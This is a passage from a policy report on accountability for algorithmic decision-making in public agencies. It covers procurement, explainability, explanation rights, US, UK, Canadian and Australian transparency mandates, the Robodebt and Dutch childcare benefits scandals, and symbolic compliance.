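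This seems to have been common. Mulligan and Bamberger describe a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for information about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure its success. Practice may have improved since then.

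American procurement rules do little to make these choices visible. The rules are designed for goals such as a good price and fair competition, and they generally allow only losing bidders to challenge a contract. Contracts are also exempt from the notice and comment procedure that applies to regulations. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking by taking expert advice, giving reasons for the main design choices and letting the public and politicians examine them. They also want software to show users which settings involve value judgements, such as the cut-off score, and prompt them to question those settings.

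The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that this would not be required for every technology purchase. A regulator could buy a spelling checker in the ordinary way. AI that arrives without a tender is a harder problem. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* warns that some proposals may bypass local governments' usual purchasing process. A free trial or a new feature in software the council already uses might do this, and rules that apply only to tenders would miss both.

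### Making the whole process reviewable

Cobbe and colleagues want agencies to keep records that let outsiders review everything from the decision to commission a system to its effects on people. They call this reviewability and base it on English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that begins before the official decides and continues through the consequences. An agency would record why it wanted the system, how the developers chose the training data and tested the model, how staff used it in individual cases, and what happened afterwards.

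An accurate explanation of a model can still miss an error in its data. Suppose the software suspends a stallholder's licence and gives three recent complaints as the reason for her higher score. That explanation correctly describes how the model worked, but a contractor who merged two registers the previous year had attached another trader's complaints to her file. A more detailed account of the model would not reveal the mistake, but a record of the merger would, and it would also help the regulator find other traders with the same problem.

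Cobbe and colleagues also object that explanations of models leave the people affected to find the faults. The stallholder, for example, should not have to study statistics to get her licence back. Most people care more about what a system is for and what it does to them than about its mathematics, and they often have no choice about being subject to it.

An agency that logs everything may invade people's privacy, and it can bury the important facts among thousands of irrelevant ones, on purpose or by accident. Incomplete records can also mislead people about the stage at which a problem arose. A regulator would do better to start from the questions that a tribunal or auditor is likely to ask, and keep the records needed to answer them. Software can produce many of these records automatically, but an official still has to write down why the agency chose a cut-off of 80. The proposal is a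 framework rather than an experiment, so it cannot show how many errors such records would expose.

### Models too complex to explain

Even if a vendor hands over everything it has about a model, the regulator's best analyst might still be unable to explain why a trader scored 86. The regulator can choose a simpler model, though it may lose some accuracy. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle says that larger, more complex models generally perform better but are harder to understand. They also tend to be most useful for problems with many interacting causes, which are common in public policy.

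The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies, so a regulator should measure it before choosing a model, as Boston's inspections department was able to do. If a simple model found 88 of every 100 serious violations and a complex one found 90, being able to explain every result would probably justify missing two more violations. If the simple model found only 60, the regulator could use the complex one to choose inspections and let officers base any penalty on what they saw in the kitchen.

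Cohen and colleagues point out that results that are hard to explain individually may be easier to understand in aggregate. An analyst who cannot explain one score might still find that traders in rented premises score ten points higher than similar traders who own theirs. This would help the regulator correct the model, but it wouldn't give any one trader the reason for her score.

Even a formula that everyone can understand may not satisfy the people it affects. When the pandemic prevented exams, the UK used an algorithm to produce school grades. Coyle explains that it gave most weight to matching each school's past grades, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It left out small classes, so affluent private schools with such classes avoided this effect. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. After a few days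 of uproar, it gave pupils the grades their teachers had predicted.

A disappointed pupil could learn from the published formula how she had lost her grade, but not why she in particular should lose it to prevent grade inflation. Coyle argues that politicians often leave a policy's aims vague so that people who disagree can accept a compromise, whereas software needs a precise objective. A regulator that automated its fines would have to decide how far to prioritise deterrence over keeping small firms in business. If the legislature had left that open, neither extra staff nor a simpler model could justify the regulator's choice.

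### What explanations do for reviewers

A good explanation should help a reviewer accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Experiments suggest that explanations often make people more likely to accept advice whether it is correct or wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people online to judge used-car prices with advice from software that had analysed photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the software's separate result for each source, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two results agreed.

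Participants who could see that the sources agreed followed the advice more often, even though agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Seeing the sources disagree didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, rather than by helping them spot errors. When software is usually right, people can get better results just by trusting it more and still miss its mistakes, so this kind of improvement is little use when an officer's job is to find those mistakes.

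These participants were not officials, and pricing cars differs greatly from suspending licences, but much of the earlier research had similar findings. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite studies in which explanations made people rely on wrong advice more than they did when they saw only the software's prediction.

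Explanations help under some conditions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites research in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice when software was wrong. It also notes that people are more likely to question software if its visual and written explanations conflict. The used-car experiment seems to contradict this, but its participants had no good reason to react to conflicts between the sources, because those conflicts were not a sign of error. A regulator would need to find out whether conflicts in its own system predict mistakes before teaching officers to look for conflicts.

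Being able to check a claim also seems to matter. According to Mishra and colleagues, whether people can verify a claim independently is a better predictor of how they rely on advice. An officer who reads "high risk because of a poor record" can only decide whether to believe it. If the software instead lists and links to three complaints, she can open them and see that one concerns a different trader.

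*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides methods for reducing excessive reliance on a system into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Making people think before they accept advice can work, but Mishra and colleagues note that it takes more effort. The explanations most likely to help reviewers therefore probably take the longest to use.

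Experienced officers may also need different explanations from beginners. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who know a subject well rely less on explanations of individual results and more on information about how the model works overall. An environmental health officer might learn more from one page about where the model tends to fail than from a chart attached to every score. Providing both could make matters worse, because overloaded users tend either to accept whatever the software recommends or to stop using it. The same kind of explanation made people more confident in one system and more doubtful of another.

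### Rights to an explanation

In February 2025 the CJEU clarified how much explanation the GDPR requires, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

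A regulator might therefore tell a trader that her score would have been 74 instead of 86 if she had paid two fees on time. She would know to pay on time next year, but not whether late fees are a sensible sign of an unsafe stall, which is a question for whoever approved the model.

The Court also ruled that an organisation claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Secrecy does not automatically override the right to an explanation, although the person may never see the details. A regulator that bought its software would need the vendor's cooperation to comply, so it should secure that in the contract.

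Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect. It also applies when an official makes the decision based on a high-risk system's output, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the right covers only uses on the Act's high-risk list, which does not include business licensing.

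An agency needs staff to honour these rights. If 1% of the people affected by 200,000 decisions asked for an explanation, and each explanation took two hours to prepare, the work would occupy two and a half full-time employees. But those employees could not write an adequate explanation if the vendor had never disclosed the factors behind the decisions.

### The case for more staff

Explanations don't help reviewers who have no time to read them. An officer with 72 seconds for each notice cannot open three complaints, however clearly the software lists them. Her immediate problem is the shortage of staff, and a better vendor contract would not help until her employer reduced her caseload.

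The remedies for secrecy also depend on expertise. Someone has to know which contract terms to ask for, and a right to inspect a model is of little use if nobody at the agency can understand it. Many financial supervisors said in the Cambridge SupTech Lab's survey that they lack this expertise, and United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* calls for technical audits that regulators are equipped to conduct.

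Mulligan and Bamberger propose sharing experts between agencies. They modelled this on two Obama-era teams, the US Digital Service and 18F, which provided technical help across the federal government. Sharing would suit small regulators that cannot justify employing a full-time statistician, but it leaves many agencies dependent on one team. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the base for its Department of Government Efficiency.

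Cohen and colleagues have little faith in individual human reviewers, but they also want to change how the federal government hires. Participants in their workshops compared federal employment to Chutes and Ladders, because leaving is easy and getting in is slow and difficult. Hiring takes a long time for everyone, and critics say it is especially hard for technical specialists whose qualifications are unfamiliar to the central personnel office. Cohen and colleagues would simplify background checks, create a new recruitment programme and restore the job protections that the current administration removed from career staff in policy-related posts. They would also make the rules on employees' investments uniform, because differences between agencies make it harder to hire technologists who work across several of them.

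Some of their other proposals could deter specialists. Senior and mid-level technologists who left the government would have to wait two years before joining any technology company that supplied, or might supply, an agency they had worked for. Agencies could no longer borrow staff from private employers for short periods, a practice that avoids slow hiring but creates conflicts of interest. Cohen and colleagues expect job security to help make up for these restrictions. The waiting period would also help reduce vendors' secrecy, since an analyst who hopes to work for a vendor next year may not press it very hard to disclose its model.

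### How to use ten new posts

If the regulator with 31 reviewers can afford ten more employees and hires only reviewers, the time for each file rises from 15 minutes to nearly 20. If it hires six reviewers and four specialists, such as two analysts, a contract lawyer and a records manager, the time rises to nearly 18 minutes. The difference is about two minutes per file, or somewhat more if specialists are paid more than reviewers.

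The specialists are probably the better choice for a regulator that buys its software and already gives reviewers 15 minutes per file. They could interpret the documentation, test the model, explain its results in terms a trader can follow and demand better terms when the contract comes up for renewal. A regulator whose officers have only 72 seconds per file should hire reviewers first, or require review of fewer decisions.

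Hiring can solve explanation problems caused by a lack of time or technical knowledge, and it can help with missing records if managers insist that staff keep them. A vendor's right to secrecy will remain until the contract or the law changes. A model that nobody can explain needs replacing or restricting. If people cannot get a justification because a policy's aims are unclear, politicians will have to decide what those aims are.

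## Whether legal duties change what agencies do

A regulator might demand better contract terms and keep fuller records because a law requires it or because its managers want to. Several governments have had such laws long enough for auditors and researchers to check the results. Most of the figures cover all government agencies, of which regulators are a minority. Inquiries into welfare payments in Australia and the Netherlands give the fullest accounts of how officials react when told they are breaking the law.

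### Plans and inventories in Washington

In 2019 and 2020, the United States adopted two executive orders and a statute that required federal agencies to prepare for AI and disclose how they used it. In late 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for public evidence of compliance for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), and could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others out of public view, but that cannot explain missing evidence where the duty was to publish something. The table shows two of these publication duties, and two later ones under the Biden administration's rules that Wang, Suzgun and colleagues checked in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025).

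| Duty | Date of check | Agencies that had complied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan for regulating AI | November 2022 | 5 of 41 (12%) | Lawrence and colleagues |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | November 2022 | 52 of 220 (24%) | Lawrence and colleagues |
| Publish a plan for complying with the 2024 rules, or state that the agency uses no AI | October 2024 | 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) | Wang and colleagues |
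| Name a chief AI officer publicly | October 2024 | 80 of 266 (30%) | Wang and colleagues |

An agency could comply by posting a nearly empty plan for regulating AI. Of the five agencies that complied, the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes, more than 30 collections of information and four planned regulations.

Some agencies could not tell whether the duties applied to them. The order that required plans did not list the agencies it covered, and when Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee, they got no answer. The inventory duty exempted 19 independent regulatory agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it missed many of the regulators with the most power over businesses. The White House budget office was also about 16 months late with the guidance the plans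 depended on.

Agencies did improve, but the jump from 12% to 86% exaggerates how much, because the later figure covers a different duty and only large agencies. All 24 main departments and agencies published a compliance plan, 19 of them on time and the rest within weeks. By then the government had set up a central website that tracked what agencies had done.

Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 said they had set up safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how these worked. Most of the chief AI officers (89%) already held another senior post, and 65% of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their budgets.

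Compliance was better when a duty gave one task to one agency. Wang and colleagues report that the GAO checked 13 AI management and staffing requirements due in March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. A deadline alone does not ensure compliance, however, since officials missed all four in the 2020 statute.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, which requires them to provide information on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of that information. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required practices in place, and they may have tested some systems without reporting it. But when an entry is blank, people affected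 by the system cannot tell whether it was tested.

Agencies also moved 32 uses of software out of the strictest category between 2024 and 2025, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the software was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which was the Trump administration's new test. The old test covered software that significantly influenced a decision. The agencies may therefore have applied the new rule correctly, but an agency that keeps an officer at the last step can more easily argue that the software was not the principal basis.

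The number of AI uses an agency reports is a poor measure of how much AI it uses or how honestly it reports. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its strategy (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

### Registers in Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain is a rare case where the same transparency standard can be compared before and after it became compulsory. In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools that affect the public, and invited public bodies to fill it in, but few did. Parker, in *AI in the public sector*, found only nine records in the public register even after ministers had announced that departments would have to use the standard.

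Ministers date the compulsory duty to February 2024. Nine months later, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent", according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. The register had 33 records in January 2025, which the Committee of Public Accounts' *Use of AI in Government* (2025) cited as evidence of slow progress. It had 59 by May, including 53 added in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It had 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The highest count is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which dates from August 2026 at the latest.

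Ministers have given inconsistent counts of the records. In July 2025 one told parliament that there were over 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a page from a site that republishes such answers. In November another minister in the same department put the number at "over 36", also according to Parallel Parliament. The second answer was presumably out of date.

The register grew slowly for most of the first year after the duty became compulsory, then much faster. The faster growth followed the press coverage, the committee's criticism and a government promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept this promise. The sequence suggests that departments responded more to a list, a deadline and public criticism than to the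 legal duty itself, but it does not prove this, because the number of tools was also growing.

Nobody knows what share of all tools the register covers. A minister conceded in February 2026 that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government in October 2024 and reported that agencies had entered only 5% of them in the country's public register.

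The British register includes some regulators, such as the Food Standards Agency and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, according to the government's *Algorithmic transparency records*. It also accepts pilots and retired tools, and the record for the hygiene prediction tool describes software that the Food Standards Agency decided not to put into live use. The government evaluated the register in March 2026, but Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes that work as a study of public understanding and trust, which is a separate question from whether writing a record led anyone to fix or abandon a tool.

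In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University released a register of about 300 automated tools in the Canadian federal government. Departments had published only about 20 impact assessments by then. The directive exempts older systems and tools that play no part in an administrative decision, so the gap does not measure lawbreaking. But each department decides for itself whether the directive covers its tool, and it publishes nothing if it decides the tool is not covered.

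Australia's Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their decision-making powers and the rules they follow in using them, as Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* explains. The information commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* examined how 23 agencies did this for automated decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that all 23 had the required pages on their websites. Four disclosed that they used automation, nine mentioned the subject without confirming whether they used it, and ten left it out. One agency, a regulator, had published a statement that it did not use AI without human oversight. The commissioner's staff found from other documents that it used software to calculate fees. The statement may be accurate, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but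 a business reading it would not have learned about the software.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme broke existing social security law, which based people's payments on what they earned each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took people's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes published its findings on the scheme in July 2023.

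In a simplified example of the error, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The tax office has a record of A$13,000 for the year, which the department averages over 26 fortnights to get A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the department calculates that it overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight and demands A$2,600 that she does not owe.

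Before the scheme, compliance staff investigated mismatches and could use legal powers to get payslips from employers. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. In 2016, an online system shifted the work of establishing what people had earned from staff to the people themselves, who were sent a letter telling them to check their income on a website. If they didn't answer, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the software used the average. The department was soon starting about 20,000 cases a week.

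Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 said that the law did not need to change. The royal commission found that this misled cabinet.

More warnings followed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not cite his ruling. The Ombudsman investigated that year but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, and the commission found that officials had misled him about the legal advice. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and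 the department left it as a draft.

Legal aid lawyers took the matter to the Federal Court. When one woman sued, the department cancelled her debt, which removed the main reason for a ruling. A second woman, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the department cleared her debt too. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had been unlawful, a few days after it stopped raising debts based on averages alone. According to the judge who approved a later class action settlement, the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

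A mandate for human review would not have prevented this unless it also specified what the reviewer had to find out. In the first year, before the online system, staff calculated debts themselves and, as instructed, used averages. An officer with the same instructions and no payslips would have approved the software's debts too. If an officer had been required to establish what the person earned in each fortnight before a debt could take effect, most of the debts would have been stopped at the calculation step. That rule would also have eliminated most of the expected savings, and a department willing to ignore the existing law on fortnightly income might have ignored it too.

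A better culture could have stopped the scheme before it began. The lawyers had given unwelcome advice, so not everyone was too afraid to speak up. The failure came higher up, among executives who did not want to tell ministers that the savings depended on an unlawful method. Training front-line reviewers to be more sceptical would not have fixed that.

Outside enforcement stopped the scheme, but only about 32 months after Carney's ruling. It could have worked sooner if the tribunal had published its decisions, or if the law had required the department to either appeal an adverse ruling or apply it to everyone in the same position. The court case also needed a claimant who would continue after the government dropped its demand for her money.

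### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked their entitlement later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, the office reclaimed the whole allowance. For example, a family with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive €9,000 and have to pay €1,000. If the parents could prove only €800 of that, the office would reclaim the full €9,000 because €200 was unproven.

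From 2013 the office used software to help choose whom to check. A model that learned from past cases gave each application a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the model gave the staff no reason for a high score. Staff did review these applications, but they began without knowing why the software had marked a family as suspicious.

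Some of the harm, probably including the worst of it, came from officials' decisions rather than from the model. After a fraud by a Bulgarian gang caused a political outcry in 2013, the tax authority set up a team to investigate childminding agencies and other intermediaries. Officials chose which agencies to target. When they suspected one, they treated every parent who used it as a suspect and stopped the parents' allowances before investigating them. The national ombudsman's 2017 report on one such case, which involved 232 families, found the treatment disproportionately harsh.

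A parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. The committee blamed the benefits office and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the courts, which had upheld it. The government resigned a month later. Tens of thousands of families have since qualified for compensation.

A mandate for an officer to look at each high-scoring file would have changed nothing at the selection step, because officers already did. If the mandate had also entitled them to see the reasons for a score, it might have exposed the nationality indicator, and earlier action by the data-protection authority certainly would have. But fairer selection would only have spread the checks more evenly, and a Dutch-born parent with €200 of missing receipts would still have owed €9,000.

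When the office stopped payments, culture mattered more. Officials could have asked parents for the missing documents and kept paying while they waited. In March 2017 an internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, told her superiors that the office had acted wrongly in the case the ombudsman was investigating and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. Officials in Australia also did not act on correct internal advice.

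At the repayment step, a sympathetic reviewer would have had little power to help, because the country's highest administrative court held for years that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and allowed the office to consider what parents had paid and their circumstances. Until then, a parent who asked for a review, appealed and went to court, as advocates of legal remedies recommend, would probably have lost. Only a different law or a different reading of it could have helped her at this step. Australia's aged-care delegates similarly cannot help a client while the rules bind them to the algorithm's result.

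The two scandals therefore count against relying on a single remedy. An Australian court ended an unlawful scheme that officials had protected for years. Dutch judges upheld a harsh one, and it took journalists, a few persistent members of parliament and the families' own lawyer to change the outcome. Both cases are also extreme, and are well known because everything went wrong. They can show how each safeguard fails but not how often it succeeds, since no public inquiry follows when an agency quietly drops an unlawful plan after a lawyer objects.

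### Symbolic compliance

In her influential paper *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how organisations can obey a law without changing what they do. Her example was employers' response to laws against discrimination. The laws did not define discrimination precisely, and enforcement was weak, so employers created offices, policies and complaint procedures to demonstrate good faith. These measures could satisfy outsiders whether or not the employer hired and promoted people more fairly. Other writers call this pattern symbolic compliance.

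Edelman's later work added a second stage, in which judges start to treat the forms as proof of compliance. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues studied 1,024 American court opinions in employment discrimination cases. Judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures without examining whether they worked, so organisations in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

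Human review mandates have the features that encourage this response. "Meaningful" is vague, signing takes little effort, and outsiders rarely see how an officer reads a file. The Department of Energy's plan, which has "None" in every section, is a fairly pure example. So are the Australian agencies that kept up the required web pages but left readers unable to tell whether they automated decisions. Just Security predicted something similar for risk assessments.

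Edelman did not argue that the posts and procedures organizations create to comply with the law are always merely symbolic. A person appointed to satisfy a regulation may take the job seriously, learn where the problems are and challenge her managers about them. A chief AI officer who also runs the IT department has less time for this than one with no other job, but her title still entitles her to ask questions. The practical question is what makes such appointments more likely to change what an agency does.

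Courts can make legal duties change what agencies do if they examine conduct. In SCHUFA, the court considered how often lenders followed a score, rather than whether a lender had formally made the decision. A court that accepts a procedure manual as evidence will encourage agencies to write better manuals. Even a court that examines conduct will not help a stallholder with a £300 fine if proving that no officer considered her case would cost her more than the fine.

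Remedies for individuals give people a reason to complain, and their complaints can lead to court rulings. But an agency can also use a remedy to protect its system from a ruling, as the Australian government did when it cancelled the debts of people who sued and left everyone else's in place. Class actions reduce this problem because settling with one member does not end the case.

Audits don't depend on complaints, so they suit inspection targeting and other decisions that harm people without their knowledge. How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditors examine. The Australian commissioner's staff read websites, so they could find missing statements but not bad decisions. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in use and found that six failed to meet basic requirements, such as adequate control over performance, bias or security. That was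 more than a year after the childcare scandal had brought down the government, and nearly four years after the GDPR began to apply. (One of the nine, the police's Crime Anticipation System, falls under a separate Dutch law on police data.) Neither the scandal nor binding law had been enough to make most of these systems meet basic requirements, although nine systems are too few to represent the whole of government.

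An auditor also needs the power to demand a response. Just Security points to the information commissions that oversee freedom of information laws in many countries, because the best of them hear appeals, order remedies and expect agencies to resist. By contrast, the American board that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy has had a small budget, limited powers and long periods without enough members to act. In Britain, the Committee of Public Accounts was "seriously concerned" about whether the department responsible for government AI had enough leverage over other departments.

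Published data can replace some of this work if they describe results. An agency may accurately state in a register that "an officer reviews every recommendation" without showing what the review achieves. If it also had to publish how many recommendations officers changed, how long they took and how many decisions were overturned on appeal, a journalist could find an office where no officer had changed a recommendation in two years. An auditor would still need to check some of the underlying files.

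Fines are a weak penalty for a public agency. In December 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the way it had processed nationality data. The money came from taxpayers, not the officials responsible, and went back to the state. Having to stop using a system, or to reopen every decision it influenced, is a stronger penalty. But the threat has to be credible, and it is less so where an agency can waive the rules for itself, as American federal agencies can.

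### Comparing law with culture

None of the audits, inquiries and experiments on automated decisions described above directly compares a mandate with a culture programme, so the debate between the two camps rests on indirect comparisons. For a direct comparison, researchers would need similar agencies, some with a binding review rule and others that changed their targets, training and treatment of overrides without one. They would also have to measure errors in the decisions, because an agency can change its paperwork or its staff's attitudes without making fewer mistakes.

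The British register is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. For more than two years the government encouraged public bodies to publish and got fewer than ten records. Within about two years of making publication compulsory, it had more than 120. This is fairly strong evidence that encouragement alone did not get departments to disclose their tools. But encouragement is only a small part of what advocates of cultural change recommend. The government never tried, for instance, counting publication towards departments' performance targets. Disclosure is also easier to achieve than careful review, because a civil servant can complete a template in a few days, while review has to be repeated for every file.

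The studies of the Berlin and Amsterdam police and of companies' privacy officers describe daily conduct more closely but cannot isolate its cause. They also did not measure whether the people affected got better decisions.

Research on workplace discrimination comes closer to comparing the two approaches directly, though it concerns private employers, not software. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and recorded when each adopted measures to increase diversity among its managers. Training and evaluations meant to reduce managers' bias did least to increase diversity. Making particular people responsible for results, through a plan, a committee or a dedicated post, led to the broadest gains and also made the other measures more effective. Some measures also had stronger effects at employers subject to federal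 affirmative action rules, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance.

A related study by Kalev and Dobbin, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), found that government compliance reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits, probably because reviewers made firms change their routines, while a lawsuit mainly made them fear another. If the same holds for regulators, naming a responsible official and sending in auditors would improve human review more than a course on automation bias. It may not hold, because responsibility for results works best when people can see the results. Anyone can count how many managers are women, but it takes an expert panel to establish how many licence suspensions were wrong.

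These findings also suggest that law and culture are hard to separate. A duty to appoint a responsible official is law, but it works by changing what someone in the office cares about day to day. When Brookings interviewed federal technologists about adopting AI, it similarly found that White House directives had often given them cover to try new things in a cautious bureaucracy. A legal duty to report faults might also protect an officer who doubts a model, because she could tell her manager that she had no choice.

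A regulator with many local offices could run the missing experiment by assigning offices at random to four groups: one with a binding rule on how officers review the software's recommendations, one with new targets and protection for staff who disagree, one with both and one with neither. A panel would then decide a sample of files blind. If 5% of decisions were wrong under one arrangement and 4% under another, the panel would need about 6,700 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if files from the same office tend to be similar. A food regulator working with 200 councils could run an experiment that large, but a small licensing board could not.

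The experiment would not fully test the case for a statute. Its binding rule would be an instruction from the regulator's head office, which staff might take less seriously than a statute that a court can enforce. A one-year trial also cannot show which arrangement would survive a budget cut or a new director, and durability is the main reason people give for wanting a statute.
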